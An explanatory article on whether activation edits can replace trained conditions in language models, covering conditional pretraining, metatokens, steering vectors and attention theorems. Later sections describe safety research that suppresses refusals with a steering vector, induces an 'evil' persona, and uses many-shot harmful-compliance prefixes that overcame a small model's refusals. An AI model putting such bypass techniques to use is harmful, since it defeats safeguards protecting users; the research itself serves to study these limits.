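# Can edits to a language model's activations replace trained conditions?

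## The question, and what trained conditions and activation edits are

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A *trained condition* is an input signal or a tendency whose effect on the model's behaviour comes from training. It can be a special token, a learned prefix, or a tendency that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts) has put into the weights. An *activation edit* changes the numbers that the model computes while it runs, without changing the weights.

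In November 2023, an alignment writer who goes by porby conjectured that activation edits could replace trained conditions. The conjecture appears in two comments on Roger Dearnaley's forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. The first comment discusses metatokens, porby's word for special tokens trained to represent a property of the text or a whole prompt. In it, porby "wouldn't be surprised" if researchers could decompose conditions into internal features, learn from those features what the conditions mean, and then build new conditions at inference time by editing activations, with effects equivalent to training new metatokens. In the second comment, porby adds that if trained conditioning and activation edits are equivalent, and if there is a way to build edits out of conditions, the process "could be many orders of magnitude faster".

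porby offered no experiment or proof for this, and the wording is tentative. It also runs together three claims that can come apart. One is that a matching edit exists for a given trained condition. Another is that someone can find the edit cheaply; an edit might exist and still cost as much to find as the training it replaces. The boldest is that the parts of old conditions can be put together into new ones, and that could fail even if every known condition had a cheap edit of its own.

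### How a language model computes

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the standard training objective: minimise the negative log-likelihood of the training text, which for a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T is

−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

The bar means "given". Everything before position t is a condition on the prediction at t, so an ordinary prompt is a condition too. A trained condition is one that has been given a special meaning by training.

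Inside the model, each token has a vector of numbers called the *residual stream*. The vector starts as the token's *embedding*, a list of learned numbers for that vocabulary item. Each layer in a stack then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the activation into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function normalises the scores into probabilities for the next token.

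Tokens affect one another through *attention*. At each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it, with weights that depend on the activations. In the usual design, a special token at the start of a text can influence later words only through attention. Its influence is added to each later word's residual stream, which is the basic reason to think that a direct addition might have the same effect.

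### Conditional training

Training on labelled text predates porby's comments. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces it to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put "control codes", such as the source domain, in front of each training document and later steered the model by choosing a code. Dearnaley's post responded to a more recent version, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which applied the idea to text that people would rather a model did not imitate.

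Korbak and colleagues worked on three tasks, each with an automatic scorer. Detoxify, a classifier of offensive comments, scored toxicity. Scrubadub, which detects details such as names, addresses and card numbers, scored personal information. For code, a checker counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide. They cut the training documents into segments (sentences, or lines in the case of code), scored each segment, and put a "good" token in front if the score reached a threshold and a "bad" token otherwise. They left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved general capability with almost no loss of alignment. Then they trained on the tagged text in the ordinary way.

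To generate text, they started the model with an end-of-text marker followed by the "good" token. For toxicity and personal information, they also set the probability of both control tokens to zero so the model could not switch modes midway. For code, they blocked only the "bad" token, let the model write "good" before each new line, and removed those tokens afterwards.

Bayes' rule describes what such a condition does to the predictions of a well-trained model. Write x for the text so far, w for a candidate next token, and "good" for the event that the current sentence ends up with the good tag. Then

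p(w | x, good) = p(w | x) · p(good | x, w) / p(good | x).

Suppose that after "The referee is" the plain model gives "late" a probability of 0.10 and "scum" 0.02, and that 60% of sentences with this beginning turn out good. If 90% are good after "late" and 3% after "scum", the condition raises the probability of "late" to 0.15 and cuts that of "scum" to 0.001. After "The pond is covered in", the same condition would hardly change the probability of "scum". The condition is one fixed token, but its correction varies with the context, so an activation edit that replaces it must vary its effect in the same way.

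Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other objectives that use the same scores, and with standard pretraining. Each model used the GPT-2 small architecture (124 million parameters) and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They measured alignment by scoring 4,096 samples from each model. They measured capability by how far each model's probabilities were from those of GPT-3, a much stronger model, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

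| Objective | What happens to low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | It stays in, behind a "bad" token | The only method on the best trade-off curve in all three tasks |
| Filtering | Documents with a low average score drop out; the rest repeat | Best or second-best alignment, but the largest capability loss on two tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Training pushes down the probability of its tokens | Works well for toxicity, only slightly for the other two |
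| Reward-weighted regression | It counts for less, by a factor exponential in the score | Small gains, clear loss of capability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The same, after subtracting a learned estimate of the expected score | Much the same |

The average toxicity score of the samples fell from 0.0141 under standard pretraining to 0.0011 under conditional training, roughly a factor of thirteen. Pretraining with the tags also worked better than adding them late. For personal information, the conditionally pretrained model scored 0.0013, against 0.0018 for a model that saw feedback in the second half of training and 0.0023 for one that saw it only in about the last tenth. When another model searched automatically for prompts that bring out bad text, conditional training and filtering held up best overall, but scores on all five objectives were still getting worse after ten rounds of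 attack.

Three caveats apply to these numbers. The same scorer tagged the training data and graded the samples, so "good" means only that a sample passed this scorer. The scorer tagged only about the safest 5% of sentences "good", so the "bad" tag covers ordinary text as well as offensive text. The models are also very small by present standards.

Later work has extended the method to larger models and other uses. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token at random positions in unsafe segments only, and a search procedure during generation steers away from continuations that are likely to produce it. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts a quality label such as "high" or "medium-low", or a short written critique, before training documents for models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. When a 7.5-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch with labels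 on the maths and code portion of the data, the average benchmark score rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and the score on grade-school maths problems rose from 35.8 to 50.2.

Cui and colleagues found that their continued-training models performed about as well as ordinary ones when the label was left off at generation, which bears directly on porby's conjecture. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) had described the effect of a missing label as unclear. The new finding suggests that, at least for maths and code, most of the benefit depends on giving the model the label at generation. If so, an edit has a definite effect to reproduce, which is the difference between a model with its label and the same model without it.

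Filtering may not rank below conditional training for larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. For the largest models, filtering increased the compute needed to reach a given level in the filtered domain 7,000-fold. The filtering targeted medical knowledge, though, and may work differently on tone or style.

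*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining the parts of the conjecture, but in the opposite order. Castillo and colleagues began with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. After quality checks and clustering, they had 844 units, each with a plain-language description. They then pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model whose predictions depend on which units are present or absent in the coming text. The units enter through a separate channel that affects how the model processes the text but that the text cannot overwrite. They report stronger steering than prompts or activation edits achieve on comparable open models, and more resistance to adversarial prompts. This is some evidence that training a condition in has benefits that editing an ordinary model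 does not. It doesn't show whether an edit could reproduce the trained condition inside the same model, which is what porby's conjecture depends on.

### From tags to metatokens

Dearnaley's post proposed extending conditional training well beyond two tags, with separate tags for deceit, anger, criminality, power-seeking, sexual content and more. Classifiers would add the tags to the pretraining data. During generation, a developer could then ban a tag by setting its probability to zero, or just make it less likely. A banned tag's probability, measured just before the ban is applied, would show how close the model had come to the unwanted behaviour. Dearnaley also listed the scheme's weaknesses: someone has to list the categories, classifier errors carry over into the tags, and every change is slow and expensive because the tags are introduced during pretraining. He suggested prototyping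 with fine-tuning first.

porby had been thinking along similar lines. An essay from earlier in 2023, *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, starts from the "good" and "bad" tokens and proposes finer ones, for instance separate weighted tokens for niceness and correctness. It then generalises to the metatoken. Take a prompt of 30,000 tokens that spells out in detail how the model should behave. Run the model with that prompt and collect its outputs. Then train the model to give the same outputs when a single new token stands where the prompt stood. In symbols, with P the prompt, m the new token and x any text that follows, training brings p(· | m, x) as close as possible to p(· | P, x). The technique is a form of distillation, in which one model or setting learns to copy the outputs of another.

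porby argues that one token can stand in for 30,000 tokens' worth of instructions without having to hold them all. Training stores the instructions in the model's weights, and the token acts as a pointer to them that the model interprets in context. porby thought that conditions might even express things a prompt can't. Asked in the comments for references, porby knew of no attempt at any notable scale, but was confident that the method would work for anyone willing to pay for the compute.

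The pointer argument has a consequence for activation edits. If a single embedding can set off a complicated behaviour because the weights already contain it, a single vector added further up might do so too. In the forum discussion of the Korbak paper, someone took a first step in that direction. One commenter had suggested deleting the "bad" token from a model before release, so that anyone who wanted the bad mode would have to rediscover its embedding. The reply was that developers could go further and block the whole direction in activation space that corresponds to that embedding. With u for that direction, scaled to length one, blocking it means replacing each activation h by

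h′ = h − (h · u)u,

which removes the part of h that lies along u. The exchange ended with a guess that simply subtracting the embedding might sometimes work, and with no experiment. There is reason for doubt. The embedding is what the "bad" token looks like at its own position before the first layer. By the time attention has carried its influence to other words, several learned matrices have transformed it, and it may point somewhere else entirely.

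### Steering vectors

Most activation edits add something instead of removing it. In the simplest and commonest form,

h′ = h + αv,

where h is an activation at some chosen layer, v is a *steering vector* and α is a number that sets the strength. *Constant steering* uses the same α and v at every edited token. *Token-specific steering* lets the strength or the direction depend on h.

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers on such methods and describes them as a two-step pipeline. The researcher first identifies how the model represents a concept, then uses the result to steer the model on new inputs. To find a direction for honesty, for example, the researcher can instruct the model to be honest on some inputs and to lie on others, record the activations, and subtract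 the lying activations from the honest ones.

The standard way of subtracting is the *difference in means*, the average activation with a property minus the average without it. The table shows a simplified example with two texts, A and B, and activations of only two numbers each (real ones have thousands). It gives the activation at the last token of each text, with and without a trained condition in front. The last column is the *activation shift*, the change in activation that the condition causes on that text.

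| Text | Without the condition | With the condition | Activation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, −1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (5, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Mean | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). Because both columns use the same texts, it is also the average of the two shifts. Adding it with α = 1 moves the mean exactly where the condition moved it. But text A lands on (4, 3) instead of (3, 1), where the condition would have taken it, and text B lands on (4, 1) instead of (5, 3). No other constant vector has a smaller average squared error here, so the remaining error comes from using a constant. How much such errors matter depends on how widely a real condition's shifts spread around their mean, and on whether that spread affects what the later layers compute.

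In their survey, Wehner and colleagues credit steering with needing few examples and little extra computation, and their comparison of published results suggests that it tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. But Castillo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which steering vectors did poorly against both. Wehner and colleagues also list reliability, long outputs and the control of several concepts at once as unsolved problems. All of these comparisons measure which method scores higher on some behaviour, whereas porby's conjecture requires an edit to match the trained condition. An edit that overshoots the condition therefore fails, as does one that undershoots it.

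### Three grades of match

How equivalent is equivalent? There are three sensible standards, and much of the disagreement about steering comes from moving between them.

- **State match:** on the same text, the edited model has the same activations as the conditioned model.
- **Output match:** the edited model gives the same next-token probabilities as the conditioned model, whatever the text so far.
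- **Behaviour match:** the edited model gets the same score as the conditioned model on a chosen test of behaviour.

A state match guarantees an output match if it extends to the activation after the last layer and both models use the same matrix to produce the scores, because the probabilities are then the same function of the same activation. If the activations agree only at one middle layer, later layers of the conditioned model can still attend to its special token, which the edited model doesn't have. The matrices may differ if fine-tuning has changed one of them.

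Different activations can still produce the same output probabilities. Suppose a model with two-number activations chooses between "yes" and "no", and that the score for "yes" is the first number while the score for "no" is always zero. The activations (2, 0) and (2, 5) then both give "yes" a probability of about 0.88. The same can happen in real models, because later layers can cancel or discard differences between activations at earlier layers.

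An output match in turn guarantees a behaviour match. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so two models that assign the same probabilities to every next token produce each text equally often and have the same expected score on any test of what they write. But a behaviour match does not guarantee an output match. For example, a model that answers every question with a blank line would score very well on toxicity. Korbak and colleagues guarded against such cases by reporting divergence from GPT-3 and the diversity of the samples alongside the toxicity score.

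In practice every match is approximate, and small errors in the outputs accumulate, because the KL divergence between two models over a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Even a gap of 0.01 per token (in natural-log units) adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, which makes a typical text from the conditioned model about 150 times less probable under the edited model than under the conditioned one. Whether anyone would notice depends on where the differences fall, and a test of politeness may not detect them at all.

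### Which way the equivalence runs

porby's proposal requires every trained condition to have a matching edit. This is easy to confuse with the claim that every edit has a matching prompt, especially since Dearnaley describes an activation vector as somewhat similar in effect to text added to the prompt, except that attention cannot pick out particular parts of it. The second claim is about whether steering can put a model into states that no text would produce. That matters for safety and for interpreting steering experiments, but porby's proposal could succeed even if the second claim is false.

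The claim about prompts is false if read strictly, because there are more possible edits than prompts. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts. The strength α can take any value on a continuous scale, and each value gives a different state, so most edits produce a state that no prompt matches exactly. This does not show whether the claim that porby needs is true.

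That claim is trivially true unless the edits are restricted. If we record the conditioned model's last-layer activations on a text and paste them into the plain model at the same tokens, the outputs match by construction. This doesn't replace the trained condition, because making the recording requires it, and for a new condition there are no activations to record. The conjecture is nontrivial only if the edits are simpler than the condition and can be computed without it. A single vector, fixed in advance and added everywhere, is the most attractive candidate but also the least flexible.

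### Dearnaley's objection

Dearnaley saw this difficulty in the same comment thread, when another reader asked whether steering with activation vectors might help against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). He replied that an activation vector represents "one thing" in the space of meanings that the model uses around the layer being steered. A model that has learned when to emit a tag has in effect learned a classifier, which can have complex conditions, special cases and a convoluted boundary. His example was criminality, whose definition is technically as complex as all the world's legal codes combined. Even his tag for deceit requires a careful distinction, since it should mark a lie but not an honest report that somebody else lied. With enough data, a classifier can learn such a boundary in full detail. Dearnaley thought that matching this capacity would probably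 require replacing the vector with something comparable to a LoRA, a *low-rank update* that changes the model's weights through only a few directions.

He added that training a tag forces the model to represent whatever concepts the tag's definition requires, which makes those concepts available for other behaviours, while an activation vector can only use directions the model already has. But he granted that vectors are far more flexible, since a tag needs a classifier, a pass over the whole pretraining set and a new training run.

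A toy case illustrates the argument about boundaries. Suppose four activations are at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a condition moves the first two up by one unit and the last two down by one. The average shift is zero, so the difference in means is the zero vector and steering with it does nothing. Varying the steering strength linearly with the activation doesn't help either, because no linear function of the two coordinates is +1 on the first pair and −1 on the second. The product of the coordinates has these values, but computing it already requires a small non-linear program. A LoRA avoids this problem by acting at many layers with non-linear steps in between.

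But the argument overlooks a possibility that porby's pointer relies on. An edit at one layer does not have to contain the boundary if the layers above it already do. Adding a constant vector can have very different effects on "scum" in a sentence about a referee and in one about a pond, because the later layers respond to the context as well as to the vector. The "good" token works the same way. Its embedding is the same in every sentence, and the weights determine its effect in each context.

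Whether an edit can replace a trained condition then depends largely on which model receives it. In a model that has already learned a tag, the edit only has to activate mechanisms that training built, and a simple vector might be enough. In a model that has never seen the tag, the edit must either use existing concepts that make the same distinctions or supply those distinctions itself. Dearnaley's objection is much stronger in this second case, which is also where porby hoped to save the most, since the aim was to get the effect of new metatokens without training them.

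## Mathematical results on conditions placed in the context

### What one added token does to an attention head

A condition token can affect later words only through attention, which runs in several parallel *heads* at each layer. A short formula gives the effect of one extra token on one head.

Call the token whose vector the model is updating the *query token*. The head computes a query vector q from it. For every token j up to and including the query token, the head also computes a key k_j and a value v_j. The match between query and key sets an unnormalised weight

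a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d),

where d is the number of entries in a key. The head's output is the weighted average of the values:

o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j.

Now put a condition token with value u in front of the text, and let a_c be its unnormalised weight. The numerator gains a_c u and the denominator gains a_c. If w = a_c / (a_c + Σ a_j) is the share of attention that goes to the condition, the new output is

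(1 − w)o + wu,

and the shift that the condition causes is w(u − o).

Suppose o = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). If a query token gives half its attention to the condition, so that w = 0.5, the output moves to (0.5, 0.5), a shift of (−0.5, 0.5). If w = 0.1, the output moves to (0.9, 0.1), a shift of (−0.1, 0.1). The average shift is (−0.3, 0.3). Constant steering would add that average to o in both cases and give (0.7, 0.3), which is too small a change when w is 0.5 and too large when w is 0.1.

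Varying the steering strength would be enough in this example, because both shifts lie along the same line. But o also differs between query tokens, which can change the direction of the shift. A token with o = (−1, 0) and w = 0.5 needs a shift of (0.5, 0.5), at right angles to the other two. The correct edit therefore depends on both the token's w and its o. Constant steering comes close only if w hardly varies and u is much longer than o, because the shift is then roughly the constant wu.

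A condition in the context also tends to get less attention as the text grows. If it had the same unnormalised weight as every ordinary token, it would get half of the attention after one ordinary token and about 1% after a hundred. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) makes the same point about learned prefixes, whose influence shrinks as the input grows longer relative to the prefix. Training can counteract this by giving the condition a key that matches most queries strongly. Without such training, the condition's influence fades over a long text, unlike that of a steering vector of constant strength.

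### Storing the condition's keys and values

The formula also implies that an edit can match the condition exactly. The condition affects later tokens only through its key and value at each head. If the condition comes first in the text, neither depends on the words that follow, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. One can therefore run the condition through the model once, store its keys and values at every layer, remove the token, and supply the stored vectors whenever the model processes a text. As long as the position numbering stays the same, every later activation is the same as with the condition present. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) uses the same fact to show that any learned input embedding has an equivalent set of fixed activations at the deeper layers.

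This is a state match on any text, so the weakest of porby's three claims, that a matching edit exists, is trivially true for every condition of this kind. In GPT-2 small, the architecture that Korbak and colleagues used, one token's keys and values are 18,432 numbers (768 for the keys and 768 for the values in each of 12 layers). The model computes all of them from the 768 numbers in the token's embedding. Storing them copies the trained condition into a larger format, so it cannot replace the training. It also doesn't decompose the condition, since nothing indicates which numbers carry tone, toxicity or topic.

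### What a learned prefix can and cannot change

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced a way to train such activations while keeping the model's weights fixed. The method adds invented positions in front of the text and trains free activations there at every layer. Training only the input embeddings at those positions worked much worse. Performance improved with longer prefixes up to a point (200 positions for summarisation, 10 for describing tables in words), then dropped slightly.

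With a vocabulary of V tokens, a single real token placed before the text can select at most V of the V^V possible rules for answering a one-token input with a one-token output (3 of 27 for a vocabulary of three). Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a single learned embedding in the same position can select any of these rules. They chose the weights by hand so that the embedding works as a lookup table. The result shows that one vector can in principle determine a model's whole response, although a lookup table is not a pointer in porby's sense. In LLaMA-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, they found at least 46,812 distinct ten-token continuations by varying one embedding, compared with 24,426 from trying each of the 32,000 real tokens.

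Their other results, on what a prefix can do to a model whose weights are already fixed, are less encouraging. When a prefix takes a share w of the attention, every ordinary token's share shrinks by the same factor, 1 − w, so if "tomato" gives more attention to "salad" than to any other word, no prefix can change that order. The prefix can only add a push towards its own fixed value. A prefix of n positions can push in up to n independent directions, but those that Petrov and colleagues trained used little of this freedom, because the split of attention among their positions stayed almost the same whatever the input.

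Petrov and colleagues illustrate the limit with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning failed because the attention head still attended to the smallest numbers first. Fine-tuning an equally small number of weights can be enough to learn a new task, so the number of trained parameters does not explain the difference. They conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but may not be able to teach a task that needs new attention patterns. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a related conclusion by treating a trained network as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data. On this view, a prompt is evidence about which task is at hand, and for some target tasks no prompt can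 produce optimal predictions without a change to the weights.

The result about attention order holds exactly at a single layer whose inputs stay the same, and Petrov and colleagues confirmed it on LLaMA's first layer. From the second layer on, the prefix has already changed the ordinary tokens' activations, so their queries and keys change too. That may be why *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that attention patterns in real models change a lot, and change more with longer prefixes.

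For porby's conjecture, it matters whether training changed the weights. Conditional training changes them together with the "good" token's embedding, so it can create new attention patterns that respond to the token, and the limits on prefixes do not apply. Those limits do apply when someone adds a new condition to a finished model as a prefix. An activation edit, even constant steering, can reorder attention within a single layer, which a prefix cannot do. Adding a vector to the query token's activation changes its query, and the new query can match "salad" less well and some other word better.

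### The context as a change of weights

After attention, each layer passes every token's vector through a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a change to the MLP's weights can have the same effect as a context. Let a be the attention output for the query token without the context, a + δ the output with it, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP. They look for a change M to this matrix that makes the MLP respond to a as it would have responded to a + δ:

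(W + M)a = W(a + δ).

The smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying M by a gives Wδ, as required. M has rank one because its output depends only on the input's component along a and is always a multiple of Wδ. Adding M to W therefore doesn't change the output for any input perpendicular to a.

The theorem assumes very little, since the vector a need only be nonzero and the part of the layer that brings in the context need not be attention. Its simple form leaves out the *skip connection*, the path along which the residual stream bypasses the MLP. In a real transformer the shift δ also travels along that path, where a change to W cannot reproduce it. The version for stacked layers with skip connections therefore combines the change to W with a vector that the layer adds, which Dherin and colleagues liken to a steering vector. *A Simple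 Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) arrives at the same structure, with a rank-one change to the first weight matrix and a change to the constants that the last layer of the MLP adds.

Dherin and colleagues checked the formulas on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems. The model's outputs with the context matched its outputs with the changed weights to about one part in a million. Because the formulas are an algebraic identity, this test mainly checks for rounding errors.

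However, M contains both a and δ, which change with the query token. Take the earlier example with o = (1, 0), and let W be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The query token with w = 0.5 needs a matrix that sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the one with w = 0.1 needs a matrix that sends (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1). No single matrix can do both, and neither can any other edit that depends only on the attention output, because the two outputs are identical before the edit. An edit would also need to depend on how strongly each token's query matches the condition's key. That information is still available in the residual stream, from which the head computes its queries.

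Dherin and colleagues accept that, for transformers in general, no single fixed update represents a context exactly. Their exact update also requires running the model with the context in place to obtain δ, so it proves that a matching edit exists but doesn't reduce the computation needed to find it. They then try an approximation, which they call a "thought patch", by computing the exact updates for a set of sample query tokens and fitting one fixed matrix to all of them by least squares. As the number of sample tokens rose from 1 to 100, the error on 100 new tokens moved steadily closer to the error on the samples. This is close to the procedure that porby's conjecture requires, which is to observe what a condition does on some examples, fit a fixed edit, and use it on other text. But the test used a single-layer transformer on linear regression, where contexts are far simpler than a 30,000-token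 description of good behaviour.

In a model with *linear attention*, the context does become a fixed matrix. The weight of token j is q · k_j, without the exponential or the division by the total, so the shift that a context causes is Dq, where D is the sum of v_j k_jᵀ over the context's tokens. D does not depend on the query token, and within one head, two conditions could be combined by adding their matrices.

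In ordinary attention, the shifts caused by separate conditions don't add, because each added condition reduces the share of attention the others get. Suppose the ordinary tokens have a total unnormalised weight of 1 and an average value of (0, 0). Condition A has weight 1 and value (1, 0), and condition B has weight 1 and value (0, 1). Alone, A causes a shift of (0.5, 0) and B a shift of (0, 0.5). Together they cause a shift of (0.33, 0.33) instead of (0.5, 0.5), because each gets a third of the attention instead of half.

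### Editing an existing token instead of adding one

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) come closest to proving directly that an activation edit can replace a token in the context. They compare two ways of influencing a head: appending a prompt token p to the text, or instead adding a vector r to the activation of the last text token, t. They prove that, under a certain condition, some r gives exactly the same head output as appending p.

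As an example of the construction, suppose that for a given query token, t has unnormalised weight 1 and value (1, 0), while p has weight 3 and value (0, 1). Together they contribute (1, 3) to the numerator and 4 to the denominator. Without p, t can make the same contribution alone if the edit raises its weight to 4 and changes its value to (0.25, 0.75). Moving t's activation three quarters of the way towards p's activation gives the right value. The edit must then set the weight to 4 without changing the value, so the theorem requires a direction z in activation space that the value matrix maps to zero but that changes how well t's key matches the query. This condition is easy to meet for a single head, because a head's values have far fewer entries than the residual stream and its value matrix therefore maps many directions to zero.

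The vector r depends on the query token because the weights 1 and 3 do. Another query token might give t and p a weight of 1 each, and the edited token's value would then need to be (0.5, 0.5). The edit has fixed that value at (0.25, 0.75), so the match fails.

Zhu and Zhu work out when the match also holds for other query tokens. Let h be the activation for which they built r, h′ the activation of another query token, and W_Q and W_K the matrices that turn activations into queries and keys. The match holds if the change in the query, W_Q(h′ − h), is perpendicular both to the difference between the keys of p and t and to W_K r. The first requirement keeps the ratio of the weights of p and t the same, and the second keeps the effect of the edit on t's weight the same. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, a common size, a query can therefore change freely in at least 126 dimensions, but an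 arbitrary new query will usually differ a little in the remaining two as well.

Zhu and Zhu prove that the error in the head's output is at most a constant times the distance between the new query and the nearest query that keeps the match. The output is therefore close to correct when a query token nearly meets the two requirements.

Longer prompts are harder to match. Zhu and Zhu extend the theorem to prompts of several tokens and to edits that add the same r to several existing tokens. An edit can still match the prompt exactly for one query token, but each additional prompt token can add a key direction to which changes in the query must be perpendicular to preserve the match. With 128-dimensional keys and one edited token, a prompt of 20 tokens leaves at least 107 dimensions in which the query can vary. From about 127 tokens on, the theorem no longer guarantees any. Editing more tokens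 can also add key directions, so spreading an edit over many tokens does not make it more robust.

Under this result, porby's metatokens would be easier to replace with an edit than ordinary prompts. A 30,000-token prompt is far too long for the theorem to guarantee a match for any query except the original. A metatoken trained to stand for that prompt is one token, so at any given head it falls under the single-token case. However, distilling the prompt into a metatoken is itself the training that porby hoped to avoid for new conditions.

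To check the theory, Zhu and Zhu ran 100 examples through OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. The number of free dimensions fell as they added prompt tokens or edited tokens. They also fitted a vector to match a four-token prompt at one query, then moved the query away in steps. The error was very small at the original query and grew as the query moved away. Longer prompts and more edited tokens generally led to larger errors. These measurements used the model's real attention computation, including normalisation and position encoding, which the proofs leave out.

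They also derive how much stronger an edit must be when it is made to one token instead of several. Adding λr to a set of tokens has about the same effect on an attention head as adding βr to one of them, if β equals λ times the set's total attention weight, divided by that token's weight. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and λ = 0.1, editing only the second requires β = 0.3. The approximation is good when adding r hardly changes how much attention the tokens get. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of the strengths tried.

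These results do not prove that an edited model and a prompted model are equivalent. The theorem compares outputs at one head, for one query token, with all other activations held fixed. In a running model, every head in a layer receives the same edited activation, and a vector that suits one head may not suit the others. Any remaining mismatch changes the input to the next layer and, once the model starts generating text, the words it produces. Zhu and Zhu suggest looking for a different vector at each layer, but they call full-model equivalence "beyond our present scope". They also report that the vectors they construct correlate highly with difference-in-means vectors, which they use in their behavioural tests of brief steering. This is some evidence that the standard difference-in-means method finds roughly the direction given by the theorem.

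### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely leads to states that no prompt produces. Most edits lead to such states because edits outnumber prompts. But researchers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, so counting alone does not rule out that these vectors tend to lead to states that some prompt produces.

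Their picture is of a continuous space with isolated points in it. Each prompt gives one point at a given layer and token, and everything between the points is a "hole". They prove three theorems about a vector that steering adds at every token:

- If the vector is random, the probability that a steered state coincides with the state from any prompt is zero.
- The same is true of a difference-in-means vector, as long as the example prompts on each side vary in length and wording.
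- If someone designs a vector to force a coincidence at one token, the steered and natural states almost surely separate at the next.

All three proofs treat the squared distance between the steered state and the natural state as a function of the model's weights. For models with smooth activation functions, this function is *real-analytic*, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. A single setting of the weights with a nonzero distance rules out the first case, and Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. The distance is therefore nonzero "almost surely" over the random choice of initial weights. They extend the result to trained models using an earlier theorem that different prompts almost surely give different states and that ordinary training preserves this property.

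They also ran two main experiments on three small chat models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They steered the models with a vector that suppresses refusals and with one that produces an "evil" persona, using ten test prompts for each.

One experiment used an algorithm to recover prompts from activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations every time. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When forced to take the nearest token, it usually returned the original prompt, sometimes with a small error, and the model responded to this prompt as it would without steering. The steered states were thus closest to the states they had started from, not to those of a prompt that asks for the steered behaviour.

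The recovery algorithm only considers prompts of the same length, so in the other experiment Mishra and colleagues used longer ones, putting between 1 and 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a test question. In Llama-3.2-1B, the longest of these prefixes overcame the model's refusals. Yet the distance between the prompted and the steered activations grew with the number of examples, so prompting and steering led to similar behaviour through different internal states. In a smaller test, the model reproduced a steered response word for word when told to copy it from the prompt, but its activations still did not match the steered ones.

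Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering a model towards harmful behaviour in a safety test does not show that a user could produce the same behaviour with text. Their theorems do not refute porby's conjecture, mainly because they concern whether a prompt can reproduce the state an edit produces, while the conjecture concerns whether an edit can reproduce the effect of a prompt. The theorems are also about exact states, so a steered state a billionth of a unit from a prompt's state counts as unreachable, even though the two would give practically the same next-token probabilities. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work, and their theorems do not cover learned embeddings or models that store numbers in rounded form.

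The third theorem does support porby's view in one respect. Suppose one prompt is an ordinary text and the other is the same text with a condition in front. A constant vector that moves the plain text's state exactly to the conditioned state at one token will almost surely fail to do so at the next. This agrees with the formula w(u − o) and rules out an exact state match by constant steering. Token-specific edits, approximate matches and output matches remain possible.

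### How closely text can approximate a steering vector

Akar (2026) measured how closely text can match the effect of a steering vector in practice, in a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich titled *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*. Akar fitted short pieces of text so that adding them to a prompt gives the model roughly the same activations, just before it responds, as a steering vector would.

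The clearest results are for a vector that makes a model answer English questions in German. On Gemma-2-2B, adding the vector produced German answers to 90% of 30 prompts, and adding text fitted to each prompt instead produced them for 86.7%. A single text fitted to 20 prompts scored 90% on those prompts and 73.3% on 30 new ones. So the lack of an exact prompt for a steered state need not change behaviour much, though it does have some effect. At half the steering strength, real text produced German answers to 53.3% of prompts, while freely adjustable embeddings in place of real tokens produced them for 96.7%, which suggests that the restriction to a fixed vocabulary accounts for much of the shortfall.

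For a vector that suppresses refusals, the approximation was weaker, and text could come close to the target activations without producing the behaviour. With only two concepts and a few dozen prompts, it is hard to say which case is typical. The German score is also a lenient test, since any answer in German counts, even if it doesn't resemble the one the steering vector would have produced.

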